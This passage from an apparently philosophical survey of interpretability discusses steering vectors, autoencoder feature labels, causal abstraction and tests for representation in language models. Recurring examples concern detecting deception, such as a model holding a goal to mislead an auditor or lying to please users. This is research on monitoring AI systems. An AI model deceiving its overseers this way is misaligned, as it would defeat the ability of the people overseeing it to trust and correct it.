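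### Cholesterol and ambiguous manipulations

Woodward's example of total cholesterol, which Spirtes and Scheines had discussed in 2004, also shows how a variable can lack a definite effect. Total cholesterol includes a harmful type, LDL, and a protective type, HDL. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) imagines a trial in which one group of patients keeps a high total through diet and another keeps a medium total. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease.

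This doesn't show that a medium total cholesterol level protects people. One patient can reach that level with low HDL and high LDL, and another with medium amounts of both, and their risks will differ. Setting total cholesterol is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that different ways of reaching the same value have different effects. Better randomization wouldn't help, because the problem is the variable itself.

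A concept such as deception could have the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher defines deception as D = F + R, where F is how much the model asserts falsehoods and R is how much it plays a role, such as a villain in a story. Some harmful behaviour rises by 0.3 for each unit of F and falls by 0.1 for each unit of R. There are many ways to raise D by 2, including these:

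| Change in F | Change in R | Change in D | Change in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +0.6 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +0.2 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | −0.2 |

In general, if F rises by t and R by the remaining 2 − t, the behaviour changes by 0.3t − 0.1(2 − t) = 0.4t − 0.2, which is zero when t is 0.5. Deception therefore has no single effect on harmful behaviour here, although F and R each do.

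A researcher's claim is unambiguous if it is only about the steering vector. If the vector always raises F and R equally, then raising D by 2 always adds 0.2. The claim becomes ambiguous when the researcher leaves out the vector and writes that deception increases harmful behaviour. A second team, with more fiction in its contrast set, might build a vector that mostly raises R and report the opposite, even though both teams would be right about their own vectors.

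This problem differs from that of a fat-handed intervention, such as a vector that changes tone as well as falsehood. In that case, the researcher can restore the tone and measure the effect of falsehood alone. Restoring F doesn't clarify the effect of D, because D can then change only through R. Dong points out that holding one part of a sum fixed makes the experiment a test of the other part.

### When is a variable fit to be a cause?

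In 2016 Woodward proposed several criteria for choosing variables. It should be clear what intervening on each variable would involve, and the intervention should have an unambiguous effect on the others. An experimenter should be able to set the variables independently, which rules out using D, F and R together, since any two of them determine the third. Woodward also prefers variables whose relationships stay stable when circumstances change, and sets in which each variable depends on only a few others. Other things being equal, he favors variables that people can measure and manipulate in practice.

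Most of these criteria concern relations between variables, so a variable that is a poor choice for one outcome can be a good choice for another. For example, if each unit of F or R made the model's answers 10 words longer, raising D by 2 would add 20 words whatever the mix of F and R.

Dong doubts that anyone will find an exact rule, but offers a working account. An intervention on X is well defined for studying Y if it meets two conditions:

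1. X would have a reasonably definite effect on Y under an ideal intervention.
2. The intervention that researchers can actually carry out lets them work out that effect.

If X has no definite effect, researchers should consider replacing it, for example with its parts. If X has a definite effect that the available intervention doesn't reveal, they need a better experiment.

Suppose two honesty vectors have different effects on flattery. "Honesty" may cover several things with different effects, in which case no vector could give the single effect of honesty. Or honesty may have one effect, and one of the vectors also changes tone. The conflict alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

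A variable's effect can also depend on its surroundings. Dong's example is biodiversity, which tends to go with stability in ecosystems. Two equally diverse habitats can still differ in stability because their species interact differently, but ecologists can treat diversity as a cause if they compare habitats with similar interactions. Similarly, if a steering vector's effect varies between kinds of prompt, a researcher can make a more definite claim by naming the kind of prompt.

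People sometimes disagree about what a variable includes. Some regard race as biological, some as social and some as both, so they would mean different things by changing a person's race. Similarly, someone who denies that playing a villain is deceptive would define D as F alone. Raising D by 2 would then always add 0.6 to the harmful behaviour. Further experiments on the model wouldn't settle this disagreement.

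The statistician Paul Holland took a stricter view and counted only treatments as causes. A treatment is something an experimenter could in principle assign, such as a drug or a diet, unlike an attribute such as obesity. By this standard, a steering vector could be a cause but a model's honesty could not. Dong finds this too restrictive because scientists often study the effects of attributes such as mass and have good ways of measuring them.

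Finer variables aren't always better. Broad ones cover more cases and are often easier to measure, and a little ambiguity may not matter. For example, if each unit of R raised the harmful behaviour by 0.28, any mix in which neither part fell would raise it by 0.56 to 0.6, so D would be a good enough summary.

Poorly chosen variables can also mislead researchers who only analyse data. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) illustrates how standard methods for finding causes can go wrong when one variable is ill-defined. It proposes detecting such variables by separating the data into statistically independent components.

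### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Sparse autoencoders supply many candidate variables, each with a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how well such labels describe the features. They used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. As usual, the labels were based on the text that activated each feature, not on the effect of steering with it.

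Ronge and colleagues first reproduced the kind of result that Templeton and colleagues had reported. In layer 18, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the researchers steered with the feature at a strength of 2, the model completed the sentence with coffee. Steering with features for sadness and regret, for phrases like "would have", and for lists also produced text that matched their labels, at strengths between 5 and 15.

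Other labels were wrong or too narrow:

| Label | Layer | Also active on | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | "coffin" | At −20, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | "exposure" in photography | At −10, the model avoided the word in advice about cameras |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 18 | "morsel" and "morals" | Steering affected words containing "mor" |

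The layer-29 feature may be a good causal variable with the wrong name. Both its activity and its effects follow the letters "coff" rather than the drink. A researcher who tested it only on prompts about drinks could easily confirm the label "coffee", because both descriptions imply the same results on those prompts. The "exposure" feature is harder to diagnose because, as Ronge and colleagues note, it might combine several concepts, or the label or the steering might be at fault.

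Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features related to coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, but only two of the five features were the most active on their own lists. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects. Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases like "cup of", including in "cup of poison".

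Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The useful strength also varied from feature to feature:

| Feature | Start of the sentence | Continuation at each strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0: baseball; 1: soccer; 2: tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0: margarita; 5: coffee; 6 and 8: hot tea |
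| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0: hummingbird; 2, 5 and 10: American robin |

At a strength of 8, the coffee feature also began to damage the model's grammar.

Some of these results may be due to chance. The model chose its words partly at random, and Ronge and colleagues report one continuation for each strength, using a fixed random seed. A weak edit could change which sport came up without making soccer more likely in general. The examples also don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for using these methods for safety.

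They recommend that safety researchers ask less about what a feature represents and more about what steering with it does. Drug regulators similarly require evidence of a drug's effects on patients, but not a complete account of how it works. The recommendation amounts to keeping the claim that steering controls the model's behavior while giving up the claim about what the feature represents.

### Can interventionism justify high-level variables?

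Anyone who wants to keep a label also has to decide how general it should be. Woodward argues that a good explanation should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to show when the effect would have been different, and no more. This seems to explain why "the model was deceptive" can be a better explanation than a list of thousands of activation values.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that proportionality can't settle which description to use. Suppose the pigeon that pecks at anything red has just pecked at something scarlet. It would be wrong to say that it pecked because the object was scarlet rather than any other colour, since it would also have pecked at crimson. But it is true that it pecked because the object was scarlet rather than cyan. Whether it pecks depends on which of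 those two colours the object is, so this explanation meets Woodward's requirement just as well as "because the object was red".

If we try to favour "red" by requiring an explanation to cover every circumstance that might have produced the peck, the best explanation becomes the longer one that also allows for tickling or an offer of food. That explanation is so general that we learn almost nothing from it about what happened. Franklin-Hall argues that giving weight to stable relationships doesn't solve the problem either, and traces the problem to how few limits interventionism puts on the choice of variables.

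Blanchard replies that the two moves towards generality are different. Turning the object cyan is one way of making it not red, so the explanation that mentions red includes everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and covers other colours too. But the longer explanation, with tickling and food, doesn't tell us whether changing only the colour would have prevented the peck. To intervene on its combined variable, an experimenter would have to control the colour, the tickling and the food together.

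Blanchard finds it useful to add other values of the same variable, such as other colours, but sees no similar reason to add separate circumstances such as tickling. Adding such circumstances can also mislead, because it suggests that preventing tickling might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling the pigeon.

The same reasoning applies to deception. Suppose "deceptive" covers both asserting falsehoods and playing a role, and a model gives harmful advice while asserting falsehoods but not playing a role. Saying that the model gave the advice because it was deceptive suggests that a ban on role-play might have helped. Saying that it gave the advice because it asserted falsehoods doesn't suggest this. Naming the exact falsehood would be too specific if other falsehoods would have had the same result.

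This answers Franklin-Hall's objection for explanations of single events, which are all that Blanchard discusses. But it assumes that we can distinguish alternative values of one variable from separate variables. This is easy with colours and tickling, but with a neural network, someone first has to say which patterns of numbers count as values of the same variable.

### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

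Causal abstraction is a formal theory of how to do this. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a few high-level variables, and a mapping that translates the network's states into values of those variables and edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, for the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the state first and then making the corresponding edit to the algorithm.

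Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of shapes and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A simplified version of their example network codes each shape as 0 or 1 and computes:

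d1 = |x1 − x2|, d2 = |x3 − x4|, y = |d1 − d2|

It answers "alike" when y is 0. The mapping translates d1 = 0 as "the first pair matches" and d1 = 1 as "the first pair doesn't match", and treats d2 the same way.

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), d1 is 0 and d2 is 1, so y is 1 and the answer is "not alike". If a researcher swaps in d1 from an input whose first pair doesn't match, d1 becomes 1, y becomes 0, and the answer changes to "alike". The algorithm also gives "alike", because neither pair now counts as matching. If the result of every such swap agrees with the algorithm, the researcher has evidence about what d1 does in the computation, as well as evidence that it affects the answer.

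Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on this task found no good mapping between variables and separate groups of units until it rotated the activation space, which describes the same activations using different directions. Distributed alignment search trains such a rotation. Allowing rotations means that a variable can lie along any direction, as most steering research also assumes.

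### Why unrestricted mappings fit too much

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit mappings to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can.
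- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns interventions whose values come from running the network and the algorithm on real inputs. Because every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. For each combination of inputs, it can pair the algorithm's answer after a swap with an activation that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of finding a pattern.

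Two algorithms with the same outputs but different steps can therefore both fit the same network. One algorithm might check whether a statement is true before outputting the opposite, while another might produce the same false sentences without any check. If the assumptions hold, both map perfectly onto the network, so the existence of a mapping can't show that a model represents the truth while it writes a falsehood.

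Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, and scored them by how often the network's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's. For a small network trained on the pairs task, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. This difference seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. But flexible non-linear mappings scored close to 100% in every layer, so they did not single out any location. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

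They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like those Makelov and colleagues had used, in which one person gives something to another. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to name the right person. Yet flexible mappings matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and the match was perfect for untrained models. Untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the mapping itself must have supplied much of the solution.

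Rotations were a better test because, in the largest model, their score rose roughly as the model's ability did and came close to perfect only after full training. But their score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

Every kind of mapping, including the flexible ones, scored about 50% for an algorithm that copied the first shape and then computed the answer from the copy, probably because the trained mappings were too small. The flexible mapping also scored poorly in another test, when the names in the test sentences were different from those in training. A perfect score on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence that a mapping describes how the model works.

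### Which mappings should count?

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't informative without an assumption about how networks encode information. If researchers allow nonlinear mappings, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but respond differently. An experimenter with a perfect mapping knows how to control the network, however complicated the necessary edits are, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation, because explanations should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs.

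One example is a circuit that checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer in one step. It has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches, but the first result and the final answer together determine this, so a mapping can still assign a value to the second comparison. To change the first comparison under this mapping, an experimenter has to replace the rules for two parts of the circuit.

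The two descriptions lead to different expectations about new cases. A child who really compares each pair should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We have no such reason to expect the circuit with the one-step answer to succeed. Geiger and colleagues therefore want mappings that use states the system itself works with.

Linear mappings are a reasonable first choice. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping. However, a 2024 study by Csordás, Geiger and others found one in small recurrent networks, an older kind of model that processes input step by step. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions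 on the mapping to differ between systems and tasks.

Steering with a difference of averages is much more restricted than any of these trained mappings, because it uses one direction and no further training. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss a successful steering vector as the product of a flexible mapping. The theorem does matter when a researcher claims that the vector changes a particular high-level variable.

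For the pairs task, the researchers had an exact algorithm, so they knew what each swap should do. To test deception this way, a researcher would have to decide in advance whether the algorithm contains D alone or F and R separately. If it contains only D, a swap that raises D by 2 should have the same effect whether the new value comes from a lie or from a villain's speech. If it contains F and R, then in the invented example the lie should increase the harmful behaviour and the speech should reduce it.

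## When is an internal cause also a representation?

A heater changes a room's temperature but doesn't represent it. The thermostat's sensor is a better candidate for a representation. Its state varies with the temperature, the thermostat uses that state to switch the heater on or off, and the sensor can be wrong, for example when a nearby lamp makes a cold room register as warm. Tampering with either the heater or the sensor could make the room warmer. Similarly, successful steering leaves open whether the edited direction is more like the heater or the sensor.

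Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which would make the question trivial. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use the word as philosophers do, for an internal component whose function is to guide the system's behaviour by encoding information about something outside the system. They distinguish the vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it stands for. A steering experiment edits the vehicle, and labelling that vehicle "honesty" makes a further claim about its content.

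### Three criteria and how to test them

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment. They are meant as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to do its task.
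3. Misrepresentation: an activation can get the property wrong.

A probe tests the first criterion. If it predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry the information.

To test whether a model uses information, a researcher reduces that information and checks whether the model does worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding trains several probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it. An edit counts as reducing the information only if it makes all these probes less certain, which Harding measures by entropy. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of 90% and "singular" 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. At 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The edit must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Harding calls this the control condition, and it serves the same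 purpose as the rule against fat-handed interventions.

Removing the information also has to make the model worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit that removes information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is good evidence that the model uses the information. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be good evidence, because the model would still distinguish singular from plural.

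To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation so that the probes' readings for the word shift towards "noun" while other readings stay the same. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

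In the toy network, suppose that h1 is normally 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones, and that the unused number h4 also happens to be higher for false statements:

| Number | Carries information about falsehood? | Do later layers use that information? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes | Yes |
| h3 | No, because it is 0 on every real input | There is none to use, although an edit to h3 can change the score |
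| h4 | Yes | No |

Only h1 meets the first two criteria, and it can also meet the third. If h1 is 1 for a true statement, setting it to 0 lowers the score for a false answer by 2, which corrects the error. Like the heater, h3 can change the outcome but carries no information.

### What steering can show about representation

Steering mainly provides evidence about whether the model uses the information a component carries. It resembles what Harding calls a modify intervention, which moves probes' readings of one property towards a chosen value without changing their readings of other properties. Steering researchers seldom check that the other readings stay the same. Harding also shares the worry that an intervention can put the model in a divergent state, in which a component may no longer play its normal role.

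Teleosemantic theories give a deeper reason to care about a component's normal role, because they hold that what a state represents depends on its function. In animals, evolution fixes that function. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of toads, whose visual systems respond to small, dark, moving objects because this response helped earlier toads catch flies. They argue that training can fix functions in a language model in a similar way, because it favours weights that reduce error. If so, a dormant pathway that never affected the model's output on any training input has no such function, and steering through it would not reveal a representation.

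Steering with a fixed vector is a poor way to test for misrepresentation. A correction has to push different inputs in different directions, but a "truth" vector pushes the probes' reading towards "true" for false statements as well as true ones. A higher truthfulness score therefore doesn't show that the vector corrected anything in Harding's sense. To show that, a researcher would have to find the statements that the probes read wrongly and correct only those. If the activations already indicate the truth when the model writes a falsehood, as Li and colleagues suggested, that layer has no misrepresentation of truth to correct.

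Other edits can also fall short of this standard. An interchange intervention relies on the source activation correctly representing its own input. If BERT also treats "tangos" as a verb in the source sentence, swapping in that activation won't correct "waltzes". Removing a direction can violate the control condition. If one probe reads falsehood from h1 and another reads caution from h1 + h2, setting h1 to 0 changes both readings.

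Researchers can't run a control probe for every property, so Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the behaviour. Harding also suggests comparing an edit's unintended changes with the changes caused by random edits of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

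### A mistake or a wrong label?

When a "coffee" feature is active on the word "coffin", it may be misrepresenting the word as being about coffee, or it may be correctly representing the letters "coff". Every theory of representation that allows error has to distinguish these cases, and the correction test is one way to do so. If the feature misrepresents coffins as coffee, turning it down should improve text about coffins, or at least leave the word "coffin" unchanged. In Ronge and colleagues' experiments, turning it down made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which better fits the interpretation that the feature represents the letters.

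The same ambiguity affects claims about truth. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy ranged from about 72% to 97%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other property that went along with truth in the original statements, though one could also say that the model misrepresents the truth of negated sentences. Yetman replies that indirect information can still be useful. Cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their signals to detect objects.

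An internal state may also have no suitable label. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that a model could use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a state, edit it and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. Whether trained models contain such states is an open empirical question, but the possibility shows that finding a representation is separate from interpreting it.

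### Yetman's case for representations in language models

Yetman defends representational explanations against a specific rival, the view that language models only retrieve memorised patterns, as if from an enormous look-up table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them can. On Yetman's account, four conditions are together enough for a state to represent a feature:

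1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets all four conditions when someone navigates by it. It also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to a traveller whose task doesn't involve ink. Unlike some philosophers, Yetman doesn't require the use to succeed, so someone who always holds the map upside down and reliably gets lost is still using it as a map.

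The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a look-up table couldn't easily do.

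Good performance alone doesn't show that a system represents anything. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". We would have to look inside her head to find out which method she used.

Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to read each square of the board from Othello-GPT's activations as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. An earlier team had needed non-linear probes to read the board because it labelled the squares "black", "white" and "empty".

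Harding and Yetman would accept much of the same evidence, but they ask for different things:

| Evidence | Harding | Yetman |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable probe reads the property | Shows information | Shows information that the system can exploit |
| Removing or altering the information disrupts related behaviour | Shows use, if readings of other properties stay the same | Supports the conditions on behaviour and causal role |
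| Correcting a wrong activation improves the output | Shows misrepresentation | Not required |

Yetman also counts Templeton and colleagues' feature steering as evidence, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and judges that these features appear to meet all four conditions. The Othello edit is stronger evidence than the bridge edit because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal after a square changes. The prediction that the model will talk more about the bridge is much less specific, and an edit that simply favoured words about the bridge would partly satisfy it. The bridge edit also took the feature far outside its normal range.

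Even the Othello result has limits. Late in a game, the model often selects a move before it computes the state of the board, because nearly every empty square is legal by then. Goldstein and Levinstein cite later work suggesting that the model derives its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules. The model could still represent the board if it works this way, but the process looks less like reasoning from a few general principles.

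### From content to attitude

Suppose that a direction passes all these tests for deception. The model may still be using it to follow a story about a liar. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides what is missing into two steps. A concept, such as deception, is not yet a proposition, such as "the auditor is deceived". With only the concepts "deceive" and "auditor", a researcher couldn't distinguish an instruction to deceive the auditor from an instruction not to. And a proposition isn't yet an attitude, because a system can take different attitudes to the same proposition:

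| Attitude to "the auditor is deceived" | What the model would tend to do |
|---|---|
| Belief | Report that someone has deceived the auditor |
| Goal | Mislead the auditor |
| Supposition | Work out what would follow if it were true |

A supposition could be harmless while a goal with the same content is dangerous. Chalmers therefore argues that safety researchers need to know a system's attitudes and not just which concepts are active. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. Chalmers expects partial progress to be possible but doesn't claim that current methods can produce such a record.

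Chalmers uses a thermostat to answer the objection that only a mind can have beliefs and goals. Whether or not it has a mind, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. He calls these attitudes "generalized", and researchers can study them while the debate about AI minds continues. Tampering with the sensor can switch the heater on by changing the thermostat's information about the room, while turning the dial can switch it on by changing the thermostat's goal. An observer who saw only the heater couldn't tell which had happened.

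Steering leaves a similar ambiguity. A "deception" vector that changes a model's answers might make the model suspect that the user is lying, write about liars more often, or try to deceive, and only the last of these would suggest a goal.

Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from standing ones, such as a person's belief, even while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. We usually think of values as standing attitudes, and steering leaves the weights unchanged. A steering result therefore needs further support before it can show what a model values when nobody is steering it.

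### Can internal evidence identify an attitude?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model isn't enough to show that it has an attitude such as belief. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the features of an attitude, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has the attitude. Herrmann and Levinstein's influential list for belief requires the states to be mostly true and coherent, work across subjects, and guide behaviour.

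Their main objection is that other attitudes can meet the same requirements. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. Acceptance also guides behaviour, has to be fairly coherent and can occur across many subjects. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they change with circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't test for this difference.

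Friedman and Duede find the same problem with intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes become active before it writes the second line. The philosopher Iwan Williams noted that an alternative such as "cat" can keep influencing the line after the model has settled on "hat", and took this as a sign that the state lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan and let it shape how they carry out their first one. The internal evidence is consistent with the model either having an intention or lacking one, so researchers would need to see how it behaves when its plans meet obstacles.

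Friedman and Duede draw on an argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers first studied the fish's responses to electrical signals that covered the whole body, which turned out to resemble the signals fish use to communicate. They tried the narrower signals that prey produce only after watching the fish hunt, and then found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour and varying the prompts, the available tools, the conversation history and the training.

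This is a strong objection to identifying attitudes from a probe alone, but it is weaker against Chalmers, who wants to interpret both mechanisms and behaviour. He traces the project to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how someone could work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a version of the problem that allowed only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's version allows internal evidence as well. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, and deny only that these are the largest part of the explanation.

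Steering evidence is also partly behavioural, since researchers judge steering by what the model writes. But a benchmark usually covers a small range of situations. Williams and colleagues point out that, besides measuring success, behavioural studies can, for example, map unusual cases and how a system breaks down. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes separately while tracking the same internal state. Friedman and Duede regard designing the data for such a test as a research task in itself, which is a reason to expect slow progress but not to rule it out.

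### Do language models have dispositions to act?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models have representations. They survey five conditions from different theories, on information, causal power, sensible patterns of reasoning, structure and selection, and argue that language models meet each of them to some degree. Belief and desire require more, because nearly every theory also ties them to dispositions to act. They consider it an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions.

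Some researchers think the best evidence that language models have beliefs and desires comes from agents that write software. Given a goal, such an agent can break it into parts, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and try again when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the code has a fault and wants to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user usually sets the goal, and the agents they discuss begin each session without memories of earlier ones. Training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than an organised set of goals. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess needn't share the aims of one writing poetry. Another is that a single stable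 goal, such as pleasing the user, produces different answers in different conversations. If so, inconsistent answers could be evidence that the model is lying rather than that it has no beliefs.

How much this matters depends on what an attitude is. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. If a steered model pursued an end consistently, across many situations and by varied means, an interpretationist could say that it wanted that end. This would be no reason to attribute the same desire to the unsteered model, which behaves differently.

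Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a belief or desire is an internal state with the right content and role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect language models to be easier to assess by this standard, because researchers can inspect and edit every activation. Steering might uncover a state that the unedited model also has, but on this view the state would count as a desire for some outcome only if it combined with what the model represents about its situation to produce whatever actions would bring the outcome about. If adding the vector only makes the model mention the outcome more often, the state may be a representation of that outcome without being a desire for it.

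## What does it show when a concept can be read but not steered?

Sometimes a probe can read a concept from a model's activations almost perfectly, yet steering along the same direction changes nothing. A failed edit, like a successful one, can have several explanations. One is that the direction carries information the model doesn't use. The direction would then fail Harding's test of use, which would count against the mediation claim.

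### A readable signal that didn't change bets

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have made final by selling. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked 25 language models to place bets after both kinds of outcome. The wording affected the models' bets, but not in the way it affects people's. For example, the models bet more as final losses grew, whereas people bet less after a final loss.

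Walsh and Barkett then examined activations in one model, Gemma 3 4B. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they built a difference-of-averages vector at layer 18 that points from paper outcomes to final ones. On new pairs of prompts, the activation for the final outcome lay further along this direction 91% of the time, and 81% of the time for prompts that asked for a bet.

They steered Gemma along the direction while it chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. A negative strength pushes towards "paper":

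| Steering strength | Average change in bet (francs) | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| 50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| 100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| 150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

The median change was zero at every strength, but the steering may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that it wasn't, because a weak push in the opposite direction should still have had the opposite effect. However, a push that was far too weak would leave only noise in both directions. Their results without steering are more informative. When two matching prompts differed more along the direction, Gemma's bets on them didn't differ more (the correlation was 0.07), so natural variation along this direction doesn't seem to affect the bets either. They steered at only one layer and only at the last token, and regard the null result as specific to that set-up.

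### Good detectors can be poor levers

Researchers knew about this gap before steering became popular. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues showed that how accurately a probe reads a property needn't match how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. For steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured both abilities on the same 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. The steering score combines how well the answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text:

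| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Choosing autoencoder features that detected the concept better did not improve steering. A probe can also detect a concept well but steer poorly, because its training rewards it only for telling texts apart, and any direction that differs between the texts will do. ReFT-r1 detected concepts as well as the probe did and steered more than five times as well, so a probe's failure to steer doesn't mean that no direction can do both.

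### Three factors behind a direction's effect

Since then, researchers have begun to explain the gap. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability P of next tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small edit, they show that:

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

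- **Capacity** is how much the edit changes the scores of possible next tokens relative to one another, whichever tokens those are.
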